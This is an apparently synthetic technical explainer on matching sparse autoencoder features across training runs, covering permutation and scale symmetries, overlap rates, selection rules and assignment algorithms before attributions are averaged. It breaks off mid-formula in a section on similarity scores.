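# Matching features across sparse autoencoder training runs before pooling interpretations

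## Why features from two runs cannot be averaged by index

Matching features across sparse autoencoder runs means deciding which learned feature from one run corresponds to which feature from another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger neural network, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity in terms of features a person can interpret. Training starts from random weights, so repeating it on the same model from a different random start produces the features in a different order, and some of the features differ too. Researchers therefore have to match the features before combining findings from several runs, for instance by averaging how much each feature contributed to an answer.

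### Activations and superposition

For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model common in this research, the vector has 512 entries. Single entries are poor units of analysis because one neuron can activate in several unrelated contexts, a problem that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) describes as polysemanticity. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. The overlap causes little interference when only a few concepts are present in any one input.

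Superposition rules out the older tools for finding directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that principal component analysis returns at most as many directions as the vector has entries. With a 512-entry vector, that is too few to separate several thousand concepts. A sparse autoencoder can return as many directions as the researcher chooses. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

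### The sparse autoencoder and its selection rules

An SAE handles an activation vector x in three steps:

p = E(x − c) + b

z = select(p)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder E has one row per feature, and each row gives its feature a score in p. A selection rule turns the scores into coefficients z, most of which are zero. The decoder D has one column per feature, and each column is a direction in the model's activation space. The sum of these directions, each multiplied by its coefficient, approximates x. The vectors b and c are learned offsets.

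A feature here is one SAE unit, consisting of an encoder row, its bias and its decoder direction. A concept is what the feature seems to respond to, such as month names. Some authors call the unit a "latent" and keep "feature" for the concept. A run is one training of an SAE on a fixed model. The decoder directions from a run are its dictionary, and the number of directions is the dictionary's width. A feature is selected on an input if its coefficient there is nonzero. One public set of SAEs for Pythia-70M has a width of 32,768 and selects 16 features at each position, or one in 2,048.

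The two common selection rules produce this sparsity differently. The ReLU rule keeps every positive score and sets the rest to zero. Nothing in that rule limits how many scores are positive, so the training loss carries a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, the L1 penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes how the penalty has the side effect of shrinking all positive coefficients toward zero. Suppose the activation contains an amount a of a single feature's direction, and let z be that feature's coefficient. Training minimizes (a − z)² + λz, and for a above λ/2 the minimum is at z = a − λ/2. The coefficient is then too small by λ/2, however strongly the concept is present.

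TopK keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the others. Makhzani and Frey (2013) introduced it in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* and tested it on images. The researcher sets k directly, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

TopK also makes features compete. For the scores 5, 3, 2.9 and −1, ReLU keeps the first three, while TopK with k = 2 keeps only 5 and 3. If the score of 2.9 rises to 3.1, its coefficient under TopK jumps from 0 to 3.1, and the coefficient of the feature that scored 3 falls to 0 even though its score hasn't changed. A coefficient of zero in a TopK run may therefore mean that the concept is absent, or that the feature narrowly missed the cutoff. A third rule, JumpReLU, avoids this competition by giving each feature its own learned threshold.

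### Reordering and rescaling

Nothing in these formulas depends on which feature comes first. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, make the point with a "shuffled" SAE: permute the encoder rows at random, then rearrange the decoder columns to match. In symbols, let P be a permutation matrix and put

E′ = PE, b′ = Pb, D′ = DPᵀ.

The new scores are the old ones in another order. ReLU and TopK select the same features as before, so z′ = Pz, and the output is D′z′ = DPᵀPz = Dz. The two SAEs therefore compute the same function, although their weights are ordered differently.

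Reordering a dictionary's features doesn't change the training loss, so the random start decides which order a run ends up with. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, note that two initializations might produce the same dictionary under different indices. There is therefore no reason to expect feature 1,712 in one run to match feature 1,712 in a run with a different random start. Even if both runs learned exactly the same features in independent random orders, on average only one feature would have the same index in both, whatever the dictionary's width.

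A feature's scale is also arbitrary. Under ReLU, multiplying a feature's encoder row and bias by a positive number s and dividing its decoder direction by s leaves the product of coefficient and direction unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2026) therefore treats two dictionaries A and A′ as equivalent when A′ = APD, where P is a permutation and D is here a diagonal matrix of nonzero scale factors. The definition allows negative factors, although an SAE with nonnegative coefficients cannot compensate for a change of sign. The usual remedy is to fix every decoder direction at length one. This matters more with TopK, because rescaling a single feature can change its rank among the scores and therefore which features are selected.

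The freedom to permute and rescale an SAE's features provides an easy test for any matching procedure. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, permuted and rescaled a copy of each SAE and required the matching to recover the permutation. A procedure that fails this test should not be trusted to match features from two different runs.

### Attributions and attribution graphs

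The quantities that researchers want to average are mostly attributions. The attribution of a feature is its estimated effect on some number computed from the model's output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use subject–verb agreement as an example. The clean input is "The teacher", the altered input is "The teachers", and the output metric m is log P("are") − log P("is"). The exact effect of a feature is the change in m when one runs the model on the clean input but sets that feature's coefficient to its value on the altered input. Doing this separately for thousands of features is expensive, so they use a first-order estimate:

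attribution of feature i = (∂m/∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ on the altered input − zᵢ on the clean input)

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has coefficient 0 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers", and the derivative is 0.4. Its attribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so switching on this feature alone should raise the log ratio by about 0.8. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every feature at once. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most SAE features but too low in the earliest layers, where they preferred to average the derivative over ten points between the two inputs.

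When there is only one input, the altered value is set to zero, and the attribution estimates the effect of removing the feature. A feature that supports the metric therefore gets a negative attribution. Runs can be pooled only if they share this convention, the same metric and the same inputs.

An attribution graph extends the idea from the output to the links between features. It needs an SAE at one layer, another at a later layer, and the part of the model between them, which is one block in the simplest case. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes it as a product of three matrices,

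W = EJD,

where D is the decoder of the upstream SAE, E is the encoder of the downstream SAE and J is the Jacobian of the block, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. It reads from right to left. One extra unit of upstream feature i adds the direction dᵢ to the activation. The block turns that into J dᵢ one layer later, to first order. Row j of the downstream encoder then converts it into a change of score. The entry Wⱼᵢ is thus the rate at which the score of downstream feature j changes with the coefficient of upstream feature i. Because J depends on the text, every input has its own graph. For the public Pythia-70M SAEs the full table has about a billion entries at each position, of which 16 × 16 = 256 connect selected features.

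The original attribution graphs differ in three details. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each entry by the upstream feature's current coefficient, so an edge measures a contribution instead of a rate. It also holds the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed when computing the derivative, and it builds the graph on transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate a sublayer's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. With everything else frozen, each feature's score is the sum of its incoming edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same product of decoder, frozen Jacobian and encoder to a model that processes both images and text. Rates and contributions are in different units, so averaging a graph of one with a graph of the other is meaningless even if their features are matched.

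For two runs on one model and one input, J is the same matrix. Only E and D change. If run B is a reordered copy of run A, with permutation P downstream and Q upstream, then

W_B = P W_A Qᵀ,

so the rows and the columns are out of order independently, and a researcher has two permutations to undo. Scale enters here too. Doubling a downstream encoder row doubles a whole row of W, which is one more reason to fix the length of the decoder directions before comparing anything.

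### What averaging by index does

Take two runs with two features each, in which the same two concepts have swapped places.

| Index | Run A | Run B | Average by index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month names, 0.8 | negation, −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | negation, −0.6 | month names, 0.8 | 0.1 |

In both runs, the month-name feature raises the metric by 0.8 and the negation feature lowers it by 0.6, but run B lists the two features in the opposite order from run A. Averaging by index therefore gives 0.1 and 0.1, two weak positive effects that appear in neither run. Swapping run B's entries before averaging gives 0.8 and −0.6.

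The error is easy to miss because the attributions add up to 0.2 in run A, in run B and in both averages, so a check on the total passes. The spread between runs is also misleading, since the two values at index 1 differ by 1.4, which looks like a large disagreement about one feature. Adding runs makes the error worse. If the features in each run are in an independent random order, the average at every index moves toward the mean attribution of the whole dictionary, which is 0.1 in this example. Pooling fifty runs this way would give nearly the same value at every index.

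### Why undoing the permutation is not enough

Reordering one run's features would be enough to match them to another's if both runs had learned the same dictionary, up to order and scale. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem on sparse coding to show that two TopK runs on the same data must learn the same dictionary in this sense when three conditions hold: every input uses exactly k features, reconstruction is essentially perfect on sufficiently varied data, and the encoder recovers any k-sparse set of coefficients from the weighted sum of features it produces. Real SAEs fall well short of the second condition. Those Li trained on Pythia-70M leave about 11% of the variance unexplained at one layer and 16% at the next.

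In practice, the runs learn different sets of features. In one comparison on the model Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose counted only 42% of features as shared. They used a one-to-one matching, which maximizes total similarity while giving each feature exactly one partner, even if no good one exists. One pair, with a similarity of 0.10, joined a feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations to a feature for single characters inside longer, often non-English words.

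If run B has no feature for negation, run A's negation feature might be matched with a leftover feature for legal citations, whose attribution is 0. The average for negation after alignment is then −0.3, half the effect found in run A. Matching is also harder between dictionaries of different widths, because one feature in a small dictionary may correspond to several narrower ones in a large one.

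### Why pool at all, and in what order

Reporting a single run avoids this trouble, but the findings may be specific to that run. People who name a feature, or delete it to change what a model does, generally assume it is a property of the model. Song and colleagues warn that severe instability can turn such analyses into "seed-dependent artifacts" (the seed is the number that fixes the random start of training).

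Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the features of TopK SAEs on GPT-2 by importance, measured by how much the model's prediction error grows when a feature is removed. Of the 50 most important features, an average of 47 had no close counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They attribute this to a single direction that accounts for nearly all the variance in the model's activations, because TopK can reconstruct that direction from many different sets of features. The pattern did not appear in the two Gemma-2 models they tested, where the direction is less dominant. In the affected models, most features at the top of an importance list are specific to the training seed.

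Gerasimov and colleagues, also working on GPT-2, report that the features which recur across runs carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction. This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's result, but they can both be true because the two studies tested different sets of features. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of recurring and non-recurring features, whereas Delisle and Tan looked at the extreme top of a ranking. Over the dictionary as a whole, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive link between importance and recurrence. But circuits are usually built from the top of a ranking, so their result for the top features is the relevant one.

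Pooling over matched runs reduces the effect of accidents of this kind, but not of errors that all the runs share, such as a bias from the selection rule or the training text. Song and colleagues state explicitly that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness to the model.

A researcher first chooses runs that differ in whatever the claim should not depend on, usually the seed, and agree in everything else. The next step is to compare weights, which requires no text and produces candidate pairs. The researcher then tests those pairs on real inputs, because two features can share a direction and still be active in different places. Moving on to unequal widths and larger sets of runs makes sense only after finding a trustworthy match between two runs of equal width. The researcher needs to explain any features still without a partner before averaging, since dropping them, counting them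 as zero, and treating them as scattered pieces of something shared give different pooled numbers. After computing the averages, the researcher words the claim, which has to include the runs and the matching rule used.

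## Choosing which runs to compare

If three runs start from different random weights but see the training data in the same order, an artifact of that order can appear in all three and remain after averaging. A researcher therefore has to decide what to vary before matching features. It also helps to know how much overlap to expect, because an ordinary result such as 40% shared features can look like a bug in the matching code.

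### What to vary

In a typical run, both the initialization (the weights from which training starts) and the order of the training data are random. Most published overlap figures come from runs that differ only in initialization. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) compared the set-ups of earlier studies in *Ablating Archetypes* and found that Paulo and Belrose gave every run the same data in the same order, as did Song and colleagues. Gerasimov and colleagues also used a shared order. So did Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), who warn in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that this likely makes runs easier to match. The published percentages therefore probably somewhat overstate the overlap between runs that differ in both initialization and data order. Varying both takes no extra computing.

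Changing k or the training text can lower the overlap more than changing the seed does. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK SAEs on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. On one of them, Google's gemini-embedding-2, two runs of width 512 shared 91.8% of their features when they had different seeds and 76.0% when they had different values of k, 32 and 128. At a width of 32,768 the difference was smaller, with 54.5% shared after a change of seed and 50.3% after a change of k from 64 to 128. Runs of width 16,384 trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

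Starting with runs that differ only in initialization and data order is useful even when a claim is meant to hold across training texts, widths or selection rules. The overlap between these runs is the baseline for measuring how much of any later drop comes from also changing the texts, width or selection rule.

### How much overlap to expect

Every overlap figure depends on the criterion for a match. Most studies count two features as a match if the cosine similarity between their decoder directions is at least 0.7. Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost never that similar. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other, no pair of features reached 0.7. Chance overlap is practically zero, so even 30% overlap is strong evidence that two runs have found some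 of the same features.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter criterion. They compute two one-to-one matchings, one from the decoder directions and one from the encoder rows, and count a feature as shared only if both give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. This criterion gives the 42% mentioned earlier for Pythia-160M, using autoencoders with a width of 32,768 trained on 8 billion tokens. The figure is 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B, at a width of about 131,000.

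Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions and match each feature to its nearest neighbour in another run, even if that neighbour is already matched to another feature. On GPT-2, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs on average. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share with nearest-neighbour matching as with one-to-one matching, so the gap between 42% and 75% must come mostly from the encoder requirement and the different models, layers and widths.

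All the runs in this table use TopK, and the two runs in each comparison have the same width and k.

| Model | Width | Criterion (cosine of at least 0.7) | Overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-2 | 512 | decoder, one-to-one | 91.8% | Peng and colleagues |
| gemini-embedding-2 | 4,096 | decoder, one-to-one | 87.0% | Peng and colleagues |
| gemini-embedding-2 | 32,768 | decoder, one-to-one | 54.5% | Peng and colleagues |
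| GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | decoder, nearest neighbour | about 75% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 12,288 | decoder, nearest neighbour, in both of two other runs | 67% | Lim and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M, sixth feedforward layer | 32,768 | decoder and encoder, one-to-one | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | about 131,000 | decoder and encoder, one-to-one | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

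For TopK runs on a language model, matching 30% to 75% of features is normal. A share near zero suggests a mistake in the matching or runs that trained badly. A share near 100% at a large width may mean the runs were not independent.

### Width, k and training length

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as width grows. Peng and colleagues' results show the same trend, although k also rises from 32 to 64 at their largest width. The trend isn't universal. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the share of features that reappear in at least 95% of other runs. When they widened the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, this share fell from 68% to 51% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B but rose from 34% to 39% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

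Agreement between runs can fall because the SAEs have spare capacity. Song and colleagues demonstrated this by training SAEs with 160 features on artificial data with 80 known concepts. The best-matching features had a mean cosine of 0.95 with the true directions, but the mean cosine between two runs was only 0.77. Each run had found the concepts, but the runs used their surplus features differently. Rarity probably also contributes. With k fixed, each feature in a dictionary four times as wide is selected a quarter as often on average, and Song and colleagues found that rare features agree less between runs. On Pythia-160M, the mean cosine between matched features was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

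Raising k also lowers overlap. Lim and colleagues trained three runs at each of three values of k on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. The stable share was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and only 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the features were dead (never selected), and only about 16% of the live ones were stable. A sum of 256 directions is also not a sparse description of a vector with 512 entries. Better matching would not make such runs worth comparing.

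Longer training increases the overlap between runs, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of features that reappear in at most 5% of other runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, so more training alone won't make the dictionaries identical.

Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether a run has trained on enough data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared runs on small amounts of data with a reference run on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match in the reference run was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. A researcher who stops training when the reconstruction error flattens may therefore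 end up with runs that reconstruct about equally well but share very few features.

### Selection rules

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five selection rules on layer 7 of GPT-2, all at a width of 16,384. Two of them, BatchTopK and HierarchicalTopK, are variants of TopK. BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a batch of tokens, so the number of selected features can vary from token to token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k.

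| Rule | Features selected per token | Explained variance | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
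| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The last two columns count only features at the extremes, so they don't measure the overlap between two runs. A feature that reappears in half the runs is in neither column. Small differences also shouldn't carry much weight, because elsewhere the same paper reports 44.7% instead of 52.2% for the first of these columns, for TopK runs at this layer and width.

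The gap between ReLU and TopK is much larger than that. At about 60 selected features per token, ReLU is far more stable but explains 6 percentage points less of the variance. It remains more stable when the explained variance is nearly equal (85.6% against 86.2%), but it then uses 91 features per token, compared with 32 for TopK. Stability under L1 therefore comes with either lower accuracy or less sparsity. For someone building circuits, less sparsity means more features to inspect on every input.

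### Why Song and colleagues report 0.80

Song and colleagues conclude that high consistency is attainable and report about 0.80 for TopK on Pythia-160M. This doesn't conflict with the 42% on the same model because the two figures measure different things. The 0.80 is the mean cosine over all pairs in a one-to-one matching. With that mean, the share of pairs that pass a threshold of 0.7 could be 50%, if half have a cosine of 1 and half 0.6, or 100%, if every pair has a cosine of 0.80.

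Lim and colleagues report both measures for the same Pythia-160M runs. The mean cosine between a feature and its best match was 0.80, and 67% of features had a match in both other runs. Song and colleagues' counts can be read similarly, since 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% had one above 0.7. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as wide as those of Paulo and Belrose, had no encoder requirement, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency for each selection rule.

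The studies disagree about which rule is more stable. Song and colleagues rank TopK and BatchTopK highest of seven types of SAE, while Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, find L1 training more stable. Dead features may explain part of this. A feature that is rarely selected gets few updates, so it can stay close to its random starting direction and lower an average taken over the whole dictionary. Song and colleagues found many rare, inconsistent features in their L1 runs. Brzozowski and Chung leave the question open, but note that the same explanation came up in a public discussion of Paulo and Belrose's paper. It is sensible to report overlap both for all features and for live ones alone.

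Artificial data doesn't settle the ranking. Song and colleagues generated 8-entry vectors, each combining 3 of 16 concepts, and gave the SAE the correct width and k. TopK reached a mean cosine of 0.97 with the true directions, and ReLU reached 0.63. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used 768-entry vectors with about 60 concepts active at a time. With 3,072 equally common concepts, both rules reached 0.98. With 6,144 concepts, ReLU reached 0.97 and TopK 0.81, and with 9,216, ReLU fell to 0.78 and TopK to 0.23. The number of active concepts varied from sample to sample in this test, which doesn't suit TopK because it always selects the same number. TopK's advantage in the first test seems to depend on conditions that a real model is unlikely to meet.

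### Runs that share a starting point

Two runs can agree because the data led them to the same features, or because they started with the same weights and stayed similar throughout training. Only the first kind of agreement is evidence about the model. The second is easy to produce by accident, since a training script may fix the seed for every run.

The SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, shouldn't count as independent runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. An earlier study matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 with good results, but Paulo and Belrose think those results likely depend on the shared seed.

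Comparing the indices of matched features is a quick way to check whether two runs are independent. If they are, hardly any matched features should have the same index in both runs, so if hundreds do, the runs almost certainly started from the same weights.

Archetypal SAEs are a less obvious case. Fel and colleagues proposed them in 2025 as a more stable alternative to ordinary SAEs. Apart from a small correction, each decoder direction must be a weighted average of fixed cluster centres computed from the activations. Brzozowski and Chung point out that every run began with its decoder directions exactly on the same cluster centres, so the distance between two dictionaries was zero before training.

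They then gave the archetypal runs different random starts on Pythia-160M and tracked the mean distance between each feature and its nearest counterpart, where distance is one minus the cosine. It fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK runs it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence. In a second experiment, they started ordinary TopK runs from the shared cluster centres. This lowered the mean distance in a one-to-one matching from 0.200 to 0.112, below the archetypal SAEs' 0.170, so the common start was enough to produce the apparent stability. These experiments cover one layer of one language model and a small set of images, without a search over training settings, but the zero distance at the start follows from the design regardless of these limits.

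Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, the runs converged, but if it stays at zero throughout, nothing was tested. They also warn that when the average activation is far from zero, directions that point toward it look alike whatever else they encode. On Pythia-160M, the cluster centres had a mean cosine of 0.36 with one another, which dropped to 0.002 once the average was subtracted.

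### Training methods that raise overlap

Researchers who train their own SAEs can try to make the runs agree more. In a companion paper on "aligned training", Brzozowski and Chung force the inner product of each feature's encoder row and decoder direction to equal one. They report better stability, better reconstruction and fewer dead features, with no extra setting to tune. If these results hold on other models, aligned training is the option that takes the least extra effort.

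Regularization usually costs reconstruction, as the L1 results show. Gerasimov and colleagues tried another form of it, replacing the squared error with

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r,

where r is the reconstruction error, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and λ is a small constant. At α = 0 this is the ordinary squared error. Raising α toward 1 gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. Fewer features were unstable as a result, but explained variance dropped substantially. They had more success building a new dictionary from features that recurred across several runs and training it briefly, which kept explained variance close to that of an ordinary SAE. The price is that one has to train the source runs first, and dictionaries built from the same source runs are no longer independent.

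Choi and colleagues remove the encoder altogether. An ordinary encoder computes the coefficients in a single step, and they suspect that its errors push the dictionaries of different runs apart. Their method instead solves a small optimization problem for every input,

minimize ½‖x − Dz − c‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over z ≥ 0,

and then refits the nonzero coefficients without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage that L1 causes. Only after that does it update the dictionary, with an added penalty on features that are active together and point in similar directions. Across four vision and language settings, the consistency of the dictionaries was 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE types, and that of the coefficients 35.9% higher. The method replaces one matrix multiplication per input with an iterative search. It also leaves no encoder rows, so the attribution graph W = EJD cannot be computed in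 its usual form.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training several SAEs is expensive, and many published SAEs have only a single run. Lim and colleagues asked whether one run is enough to predict which of its features are stable, meaning that they would reappear in other runs. They score each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was neighbour crowding, the mean cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Activation frequency scored 0.610. A classifier that combined both with four other statistics, such as a feature's mean activation and its contribution to reconstruction, reached 0.869.

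Features in crowded regions were more stable across runs. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. A crowded feature might pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so they also compared activations on real text. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so the matches there appear to be genuine.

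A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M also worked on two larger Pythia models, scoring within about 0.01 of classifiers fitted on those models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after each statistic was rescaled to GPT-2's own mean and spread, but 0.414, worse than guessing, without rescaling. A classifier fitted on an early stage of training also did poorly on a late one. Such a classifier can help a researcher decide which features of a single published SAE to rely on, but it can't replace matching when the aim is to pool interpretations, because it cannot identify a feature's partner in another run.

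## Matching two runs by their weights

A researcher can match two runs of equal width from little more than their weights. The usual procedure builds on that of Paulo and Belrose and has five steps for runs A and B:

1. Remove the dead features from both dictionaries.
2. Divide every decoder direction by its length.
3. Compute the cosine between every feature in A and every feature in B. This gives a matrix C with one row per feature of A and one column per feature of B.
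4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total cosine.
5. Discard every pair whose cosine falls below a threshold, usually 0.7.

The last step is essential because a one-to-one pairing gives a partner even to features that have no real counterpart.

### Preparing the dictionaries

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that a dead feature still has a decoder direction, although it doesn't affect what the model computes. Leaving dead features in the comparison usually lowers the measured similarity between runs. Methods that revive them during training can temporarily raise it. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu reports that one such method raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of ordinary runs.

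Researchers normally find dead features by running the autoencoder on text and counting how often each feature is active. The sample has to be large, because a rare feature can look dead in a small one. The rarest matched features that Song and colleagues examined were active 0.1 to 2.4 times per million tokens. A feature that is active once per million tokens on average has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of one million tokens, and a 5% chance in a sample of three million.

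Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, filter features without using any text. They keep a feature only if the cosine between its encoder row and decoder direction is above 0.1. This removes features whose weights have collapsed to zero, but it can also remove genuine matches. In one of their experiments on images of handwritten digits, 3.2% of all features were shared between runs, compared with only 0.6% of those that passed the filter, so the filter must have removed most of the shared features.

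The shared percentage also depends on how many features stay live. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK training on Pythia-70M, and the shared fraction of live features rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40 the penalty also cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, which is proportionally a much smaller gain than the rise in the percentage, so it is best to report the count as well.

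Once every direction has length one, the cosine is the dot product. Both dictionaries must use the same coordinates. Some training code standardizes the activations first, which changes the angles between directions if it rescales each entry separately. Gerasimov and colleagues fold the standardization back into the weights before normalizing the decoder.

Studies differ on whether to keep the sign of the cosine. Song and colleagues, like Jedryszek and Crook, take its absolute value, so opposite directions count as identical. Peng and colleagues keep the sign for SAEs and drop it only for principal components, whose signs are arbitrary. Keeping the sign is safer for SAEs with nonnegative coefficients, because they tend to split a signed quantity into two features. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs on networks that solve differential equations and found one feature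 for the positive values of a solution and another for the negative values. Matching by absolute cosine could pair the positive feature from one run with the negative feature from the other, and averaging their attributions would then combine opposite effects.

### The assignment problem

Finding the best one-to-one pairing is known as the assignment problem. If π(i) is the partner in B of feature i in A, the task is to choose the permutation π that maximizes

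C₁,π(1) + C₂,π(2) + … + C_F,π(F),

where F is the width. Trying all the permutations is hopeless, but the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the exact optimum in a time that grows with the cube of F. Paulo and Belrose use the version in SciPy, a standard Python library, where the function is called linear_sum_assignment.

At a width of 65,536, one matching took Song and colleagues a few hours on a multi-core processor. Matching at twice that width would take about eight times as long. Memory is also a constraint because the matrix at a width of 65,536 has 4.3 billion entries and fills 17 gigabytes at four bytes each.

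A small example shows why the choice of pairing rule can matter. Suppose two runs with three features each have these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest entry in each row. It matches both A1 and A2 to B1 and leaves B2 unmatched, although B2 is very similar to A1.

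Greedy matching takes the largest entry in the table, deletes its row and column, and repeats. It starts with A1–B1 at 0.92. That leaves A2 with B2 at 0.30 and A3 with B3 at 0.20, for a total of 1.42. The optimal pairing is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with a total of 0.88 + 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.98. Compared with greedy matching, it loses 0.04 on A1 and gains 0.60 on A2.

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing by adjusting the table until the conflicts disappear. Every one-to-one pairing uses column B1 exactly once, so subtracting 0.04 from that whole column lowers every total by 0.04 and leaves their ranking unchanged. Row A1 then has 0.88 in both of its first two columns, and row A2 has 0.86 in the first. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 now gives every row a largest entry without using any column twice. No pairing can have a higher total, so this one is optimal. The algorithm makes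 such adjustments systematically for tables of any size.

A3 and B3 have a cosine similarity of only 0.20 and were paired because no other features were left. With a threshold of 0.7, the researcher keeps A1–B2 and A2–B1 and records A3 and B3 as unmatched.

Applying the threshold only at the end can also lose a good match. Suppose each run has two features, with cosines of 0.75 and 0.50 in the first row and 0.50 and 0.10 in the second. The optimal pairing uses the two 0.50 entries, because 0.50 + 0.50 is more than 0.75 + 0.10. The threshold then rejects both pairs, and the 0.75 match is lost. Setting every entry below the threshold to zero before running the algorithm prevents this. It can also save time, because the table then usually splits into many small groups that the algorithm can handle separately.

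### Nearest neighbours on real dictionaries

On real dictionaries, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching give almost the same results. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of features that found a match under each rule and measured an overlap of 0.978 ± 0.001 (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one). The two rules also gave similar results in Paulo and Belrose's runs. When a feature's nearest neighbour in those runs is more similar to it than its one-to-one partner, that neighbour has been assigned to another feature.

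Geometry helps explain why conflicts are rare. If two features in run A both have a cosine of at least 0.9 with the same feature in run B, their cosine with each other must be at least 0.62, so conflicts between very good matches require near-duplicates within one dictionary. Choi and colleagues look for such duplicates directly by clustering the live decoder directions at cosine thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

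Nearest-neighbour matching is therefore good enough for estimating how many features two runs share, and it avoids the cubic running time. But pooling requires a one-to-one matching. In the example above, nearest-neighbour matching would average B1's attribution into both A1 and A2 and leave out B2's.

### Mean maximum cosine and PW-MCC

Two scores summarize how similar a pair of dictionaries is. The mean maximum cosine averages each feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour:

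MMC(A→B) = (1/F) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ),

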